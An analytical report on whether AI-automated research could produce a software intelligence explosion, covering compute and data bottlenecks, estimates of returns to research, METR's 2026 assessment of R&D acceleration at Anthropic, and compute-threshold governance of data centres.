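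Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the computing power available for experiments does matter to algorithmic progress. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around 3× to 4× a year. This suggests that compute contributes to progress, but it doesn't show whether labour could replace it. For evidence on that, Epoch AI uses a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, corresponding to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, an explosion in software progress would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

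Epoch AI also argues that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding it up. This was reasonable in early 2025, when AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved, but according to Chan and colleagues, it wrote over 80% by May 2026. Epoch AI called all this evidence low-quality and did not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

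Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with several reasons not to apply estimates of ρ from the wider economy, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, to AI research. The estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. They also tend to measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and the estimates move closer to 0. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise their work within days or weeks. The point about extrapolation is hard to answer, but it leaves the true ceiling unknown, and that ceiling could be lower or higher than the formula implies.

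The manufacturing figures also cover only the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems doing research could become cleverer and faster too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best. The median guess was six times faster, which would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4. After talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases his preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, on these judgements, but they concern the very quantity in dispute, so a sceptic can simply disagree.

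Davidson's most interesting reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can train twice as many with the same chips. Effective compute for experiments would therefore grow during an intelligence explosion, even with no new hardware. The obvious objection is that useful experiments have to be near the size of the largest training runs, and more efficient algorithms don't let a fixed stock of chips support more of those. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

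This is good evidence against the extreme view that only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose at the same time and could have partly compensated for one. Some of the measured progress also came from old innovations that became more valuable as training runs grew, and that part did not depend on new discoveries.

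Davidson adds that researchers can improve AI in many ways, including through small experiments, better data and better software around a finished model. The formula treats the scarcest input as a limit on all progress, but researchers could switch to whichever method needs the least compute. Barnett's catalogue partly supports this, since a quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing operations. However, most of those innovations make large clusters easier to use, so they would help less if the supply of chips were frozen.

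The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of a similar amount of software progress.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute and staff can substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company changed its mix of staff and compute as prices changed. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per employee, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that staff and compute are substitutes.

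The first estimate measured compute in operations. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies responded by buying so much more compute that its share of their spending rose. Companies behave this way when compute can readily replace labour, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was σ = 2.58. At that value, a limited supply of compute would not cap the pace of research.

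The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Compute's share of spending again rose, which would happen under these prices only if companies could not easily replace the experiments with labour. The estimate was σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

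The same spending records therefore support either conclusion, depending on what counts as the input. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct, and both estimates have serious problems.

The companies do not publish their research compute for each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year of nine times the compute of the final training runs, although the two figures may use different definitions of research. Using the wrong ratio would distort the results only if the true ratio changed over time. The second version is affected most, because a constant ratio implies that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year. One of its two inputs then never varies, and the estimate reflects only changes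 in the number of employees, so it is weak evidence that compute is a hard limit.

The first version doesn't account for better algorithms, which let researchers learn more from each operation and so make compute cheaper than chip prices alone suggest. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute for this in a robustness check, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ above 1 makes the inputs substitutes, while one below 1 makes them complements. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 300. The standard error is about 0.1, so the data are also consistent with no ceiling.

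Cunningham and colleagues, with whom Whitfill and Wu later worked, call these findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and think that whether compute is a bottleneck depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible.

### Experiments that could settle it

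A company could learn much more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing the human researchers with AI systems. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing directly how well algorithms from small training runs carry over to large ones, but only a few companies have enough chips to do this at the frontier.

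One recent test suggests that a model can get more out of experiments by thinking more. *TasteVal* (2026) set Anthropic's Opus 5.0 model to work on AI research tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The more the model thought, the larger the efficiency gains it found. This is evidence that thinking can partly substitute for experiments, but it comes from one model over a limited range, and it can't show whether the gains would continue with a thousand times as much thinking.

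AI systems that do research need chips to run, and so do the experiments they design. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the two, so a limit on its hardware would restrict both. The same limit would not change the number of human researchers.

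## Whether algorithmic improvement is slowing down or speeding up

Algorithmic progress could slow down even while the supply of chips keeps growing, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and AI companies may run short of useful data. It could also speed up as AI systems do more of the research. Both could happen at once, and the overall pace would then depend on which effect is stronger.

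### Ideas that get harder to find

In many fields, each advance takes more work than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Chips still improved at a steady rate, because the industry kept hiring. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times. We can write this kind of relationship as

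A = R^r,

where R is all the research effort so far, A is the efficiency it has produced, and r is the returns to research. Doubling R multiplies A by 2^r. If both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R, or about 5 for chips.

Algorithmic progress slows if the workforce stops growing, even when r is high. A fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to R every year, so each doubling of R takes longer than the last, and so does each doubling of A.

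Software seems to have lower returns than chips. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but with wide uncertainty ranges.

### When progress feeds on itself

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so the effort they add each year is proportional to A:

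dR/dt = cA = cR^r,

where c is a constant. To double A, the AI researchers have to increase R by a factor of 2^(1/r). Once they have done so, they work twice as fast. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time. At r = 1.2, that time is about nine times the length of the first doubling. Real growth would stop before then, once algorithms reached whatever limit there is on their efficiency.

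If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% longer | 32 years | 86 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |

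The derivation leaves out the ceiling that a fixed stock of chips for experiments could impose, even when r is high.

### Estimates of r for AI

In its 2025 forecasts, Forethought used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both explosive progress and progress that slows fairly quickly.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms have been improving. If research effort on AI has grown 2.5× a year and efficiency has grown 3× a year, then r = ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.2. With the same growth in research effort, r is about 2.5 if efficiency has grown 10× a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. It is only about 0.3 if efficiency has grown 30% a year, Byrnes's figure for the core learning algorithm. A faster measured rate of progress therefore raises the estimate of r, unless research effort has also grown faster than assumed. But the fastest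 measured rates are for catch-up progress, and frontier progress is the better guide to r here.

The estimate of r is lower if algorithmic progress depends on growth in training compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether algorithms would have improved half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware grows slowly by definition, so the relevant r would be half the historical one. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would take 86 years instead of three. An estimate of 2.5 would fall to 1.25, which is still enough for an explosion. Forethought says this effect "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", a large concession in a paper that mostly argues against bottlenecks.

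### Whether AI will run out of data

Forethought accepts that limits on data have started to reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. It also thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. The internet is full of computer code but has little that shows how a good researcher decides what to try next. If the skills models learn through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

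Forethought expects data to matter less once AI systems can do the research. Better algorithms need less data as well as less compute, so progress doesn't require a growing dataset. Researchers have needed more and more compute to run more experiments, but they can reuse the same data in each one.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Filtering text and paying experts both collect skill that people already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. An AI better than the best human researchers would have nobody to learn from, and would have to use scarce compute to produce better examples itself.

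If better data caused most of the recent efficiency gains, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests, forecasters who extend the historical trend may be assuming that a limited source of gains will last. Forethought acknowledges that forecasts, including its own, would be too aggressive in that case. It still expects data quality to keep rising, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and because a model can write better examples by thinking for longer. In many areas, training data is already close to the level of top experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible but does not establish, any slowdown from limits on data quality is probably small.

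### The paradigm tax

Forethought also describes a disadvantage that it calls a paradigm tax. If an AI company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, the AI systems would probably be much faster and more numerous than the people but worse at learning from a few examples. They would understand the transformer because they had read millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that use it. When they invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and they might be worse than people at working with it.

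The AI systems would have to write a large and varied set of examples of the new method for the next model's training data, because today's models don't learn such ideas from a single paper. Companies could also work on making models learn from fewer examples, and once they succeeded, this extra work would no longer be needed.

Forethought thinks that these problems would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. The formula supports this. If each step takes 50% longer, c falls by a third and r doesn't change. At r = 1.2, a 1,000-fold gain would take 4.7 years instead of 3.1, and each doubling would still be faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

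Whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the assumption of a constant handicap, though. Suppose the cost of making good data rises in proportion to A^k as AI systems improve. The useful effort they supply is then proportional to A^(1−k), and progress accelerates only if r(1 − k) is above 1. With r = 1.2, a k of one-sixth is enough to prevent acceleration, and this means the cost rises by 12% with each doubling of efficiency. Nobody knows whether it would rise that fast, but it might if the problems a model can still learn from become harder to invent and check as the model gets better.

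Patel rejects an earlier step of the plan. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls it "super implausible" that automated researchers who lack a child's ability to learn will work out how to build that ability, which people have been trying to do for most of a century. He adds that AI companies behave as if they don't believe it either, since they pay for training environments that teach models to use Excel and web browsers. This would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job.

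The companies' behaviour is weak evidence, since a model that can use Excel makes money now, whatever they expect in two years. Patel's main objection is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the assumption that a system must already learn well to find a better learning algorithm. A poor learner could still be good at inventing and testing candidate algorithms, because experiments give a clear score. Evolution produced human learning without understanding anything, but it took an enormous amount of trial and error, so AI systems might need far more experiments than their chips can run.

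Forethought makes a good argument that a better learning algorithm, if AI systems found one, would work outside the data centre. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero could master Go with the same learning method it used for chess. Developers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. After such a discovery, gathering data on ordinary jobs might be quick. A thousand people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience, although many companies might refuse to share such recordings.

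### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the current pace comes from Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data, with access to unreleased models' test scores and figures on training compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

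The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single scale. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case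 some of the acceleration isn't real. Anthropic may also tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the algorithmic part of progress must have sped up by more than the total. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress. If the share was 70% and training compute kept growing at its old rate, the algorithmic part would have become (1.9 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.3 times as fast. A company whose algorithms had been improving 3× a year would now be improving them 3^2.3 ≈ 12× a year. This calculation is rough because longer reasoning at inference can also raise test scores.

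METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain. On that estimate, without AI assistance, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

### Why diminishing returns made this surprising

METR says in its summary that a clear acceleration is unlikely unless other inputs increase remarkably, because of diminishing returns and the reliance on growing compute.

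Suppose, for example, that research effort has been growing 2.5-fold a year and a new AI tool suddenly doubles every researcher's output. Progress immediately doubles in speed, but the researchers also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. After a year, progress is only 25% faster than it would have been without the tool. To keep progress at double speed for the whole year, AI would have to keep increasing their output further. Anthropic's employees report something like this, since their estimates of how much AI helps them doubled within a few months.

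METR gives reasons why its estimate of the pace could be too low or too high. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or because the index has sometimes understated improvements in real-world usefulness. It may be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which makes any later period look fast. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer or a grader can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks.

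### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic employees' own estimates of their productivity are much higher than METR's figure for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

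Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives more systematic figures. It reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to the technology news site The Decoder. The median respondent in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

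Such numbers have been hard to confirm in controlled experiments. METR (2026) randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools from late 2025. For 47 newly recruited programmers, the measured gain was 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. But the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI were more likely to be missing from the experiment, so the true gain could be much larger.

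Several things reduce a large gain for one person to a small gain for the field. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, a speed-up of only 1.8×. Algorithmic research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and algorithms are only one source of overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* uses this reasoning to estimate that a 1.6× speed-up in engineering makes progress 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. It predates Mythos, so its numbers are now too low, but the reasoning still applies.

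The same steps could connect the employees' answers with METR's. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research, as estimated, and labour really has become 12 times as productive, then the formula for research effort with ρ = 0 gives a rise in effort by a factor of 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, the overall pace becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 2.3 ≈ 1.9 times its earlier rate. The match with METR's 1.9 is partly luck, since nobody has much confidence in the figure of 12, but the calculation shows that huge individual gains are compatible with a doubled pace.

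Some evidence suggests that the work AI does less well doesn't strictly limit research output. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR considers Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instant coding would only let them double the time they spend on other work. They could finish at most twice as many projects and would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers are replacing other work with code, or that much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa concludes that the average researcher's output has probably more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

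### The bottlenecks that remain

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Mowshowitz nevertheless sees no clear obstacle, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. At that point, AI systems would develop their successors without human help.

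That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR measured. Anthropic's researchers still mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that he shares many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he reports METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could by default increase further. OpenAI is targeting March 2028 for an AI researcher model, according to The Indian Express.

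The evidence weakens the idea that a shortage of data, or of easy discoveries, is already slowing the leading companies. If either shortage were severe in 2026, Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute. Even the low estimate of 1.4 would be hard to explain. The acceleration is weaker evidence about whether AI companies are missing a deeper idea about learning, because the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, on which current methods do best.

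Hardware could still plausibly limit algorithmic progress. Training compute kept growing throughout METR's study, and METR ruled out only that this growth had sped up. Scale-dependent methods could therefore have kept gaining value, and the results don't show what r would be if hardware stopped growing.

A doubled pace is also too small an increase to show whether experiments are a bottleneck. With ρ = −0.4 and the same weights as before, making labour 12 times as productive would raise the overall pace to about 1.6 times its old level, and unlimited labour would raise it to only 2.2 times. Both figures fall within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A bottleneck that tight would no longer be credible if Anthropic's pace rose clearly above 2.2 times its old level while its experiment compute grew no faster than before.

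## What monitoring large data centres can and cannot stop

Governments that want to control AI development usually start with chips, because data and ideas are harder to control. People can copy a dataset or a program at almost no cost, and an inspector can't see what a researcher knows. A large training run needs thousands of expensive machines, a building to put them in and a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that sellers can refuse to sell chips to particular customers, and that regulators can measure computing power more easily than ideas or data.

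Only a few companies make AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from Barnett's institute (MIRI). Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China has begun to build its own supply chain, but inspectors could still track most new chips from the few factories that make them.

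Chips that are already installed are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs using signals such as power use and network traffic have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against uncooperative operators.

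### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

| Rule | Training compute | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Public reports, plus a published safety framework for large companies | In force |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Proposed |
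| Scher and colleagues | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | Proposed |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft or tampering (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the rules for many other AI systems but not these duties, according to the National Law Review.

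California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold but counts more computation towards it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10²⁶ operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no standards for these documents. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

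Both laws start from compute figures that developers report themselves, and neither involves monitoring data centres. In April 2026, neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check those figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A 2023 US executive order came closer to monitoring data centres, because it also required reports from companies that hosted clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. Another order revoked it in January 2025.

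The draft treaty would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would have 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first review the run's code and data. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain one.

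The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model will need, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a specific limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, they would take more than six years to make up that thousandfold difference.

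### Whether to raise or lower a threshold

European governments have mostly argued about raising the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, but that the European Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

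That article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". These two developments can call for opposite changes, depending on the purpose of the rule. Cheaper hardware pushes more models over a fixed threshold, so a regulator who wants to cover only the few leading models has to raise it. A regulator who wants to cover a particular dangerous capability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023. Raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would therefore exempt models with up to 270 times the effective compute that the original threshold allowed.

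The EU can partly address this because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's legislators anticipated the problem but did not solve it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

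### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes C₀ FLOP today, and that better algorithms reduce this requirement by a factor of g every year. After t years, the requirement is C₀/gᵗ. If a small, unmonitored site can supply Cₘ FLOP, it can train the system once C₀/gᵗ has fallen to Cₘ. Solving for t gives the time left:

t = ln(C₀/Cₘ) / ln(g).

We can set C₀ at 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025, and Cₘ at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could perform 2 × 10²³ operations in just under five months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The requirement then has to fall 500-fold to reach Cₘ. The table shows how long that takes at the rates estimated earlier, including if the first dangerous system needs a tenth as much compute or ten times as much.

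| Annual fall in compute needed | C₀ = 10²⁵ FLOP | C₀ = 10²⁶ FLOP | C₀ = 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 10× | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 60× | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

Stricter limits on small sites add little time, because the time t depends on the logarithm of the gap. Halving the unmonitored limit to eight H100s, an option Scher and colleagues consider, would add about eight months if algorithms improve 3× a year and two months if they improve 60×. To keep pace with 3× a year, the limit would have to fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

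The calculation holds Cₘ constant, which is reasonable if the law limits a site's computing power. If the only limit on a small site is its budget, Cₘ grows as chips get cheaper. Computing power per dollar has been improving about 1.3-fold a year, which would shorten the 5.7 years to 4.6.

A more important assumption is that the gains hold at small scale. A site with sixteen chips would benefit less from scale-dependent methods such as the transformer. Forethought calculated a rate of 1.9× a year for constant training compute. At that rate, a 500-fold reduction would take 9.7 years. It could take much longer, since the rate depends on the one-time switch to the transformer. It might even be impossible, because the lowest ceiling on future efficiency gains that Epoch AI considers in *GATE* is 50-fold.

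But small models have improved quickly in recent years. The 50-fold fall in compute that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers happened entirely at scales within reach of the sixteen-chip site. Distillation probably explains some of that fall, and a small group could use distillation only if a larger model with the dangerous capability already existed. So 5.7 years is a reasonable planning figure for a system that somebody has already built and others want to copy, but it is probably too short for one that a small group would have to invent by itself, unless the group found an entirely new method.

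### The largest developers usually get there first

The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which an existing capability gets cheaper, can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price.

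But because of the performance effect, large developers also get better models for the same money, so cheaper training does not by itself let small developers overtake them. Suppose that a capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, and that three developers can afford 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, the largest developer can reach the capability in 2.1 years, the next in 4.2 and the smallest in 7.8. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, they can reach it in 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7 years. The order is the same in both cases, but faster progress shortens the gap between the largest and the smallest from 5.7 years to 2.7.

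Heim and Pilz call this interval the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. During this period, a government that knows about the capability can prepare for its spread, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In the 3× case, if the largest developer also raises its training compute fivefold a year, it reaches the capability after only ten months, and the critical period lengthens to almost seven years. Governments therefore have a strong reason to watch the biggest data centres, where they can expect the earliest warning.

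The model assumes that all developers benefit equally from better algorithms and use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, leading companies keep some methods secret, which lengthens the critical period. The period ends at once if a company publishes its model's weights or somebody steals them. If a small group discovered a much better method and kept it secret, the largest developer would not come first.

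A lead also matters less once a capability is good enough for its purpose. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one now gives its owner almost no advantage. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Something similar could happen with weapons, because a model doesn't need to be the best to design a deadly pathogen. Large developers could use their stronger models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models exploit them. This may not work in biology, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a disease designed by a somewhat weaker one.

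Dangerous models don't have to be large. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, 100,000 times less than the EU's threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help develop biological weapons. Rules on large training runs are unlikely to catch such specialised models, which therefore need separate controls.

### Why training compute is a poor measure of danger

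Developers can now improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it uses extra inference. If these numbers were right, they would reduce the 5.7 years in the earlier calculation to 1.5. The thresholds in force do not count inference.

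However, a small site that uses a hundred times as much compute on each answer can produce only a hundredth as many. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of computing power, they may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Monitoring would then help against someone who needs millions of answers, but someone who needs only one good design could still get it from a small site.

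Ansari points out that developers can turn a modest model into a powerful agent by giving it tools, a lasting memory and a program that lets it work in a loop. They may do this long after training has ended, without using more training compute. Other developers compress models until they run on consumer hardware.

Ansari calls it "empirically false" that training compute determines capability at the frontier. Taken literally, this is right, but training compute may still be the best single predictor of capability. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the performance at the frontier to it, though their data ended when reasoning models were still new. Ansari accepts that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening, after which regulators can test the models that exceed them.

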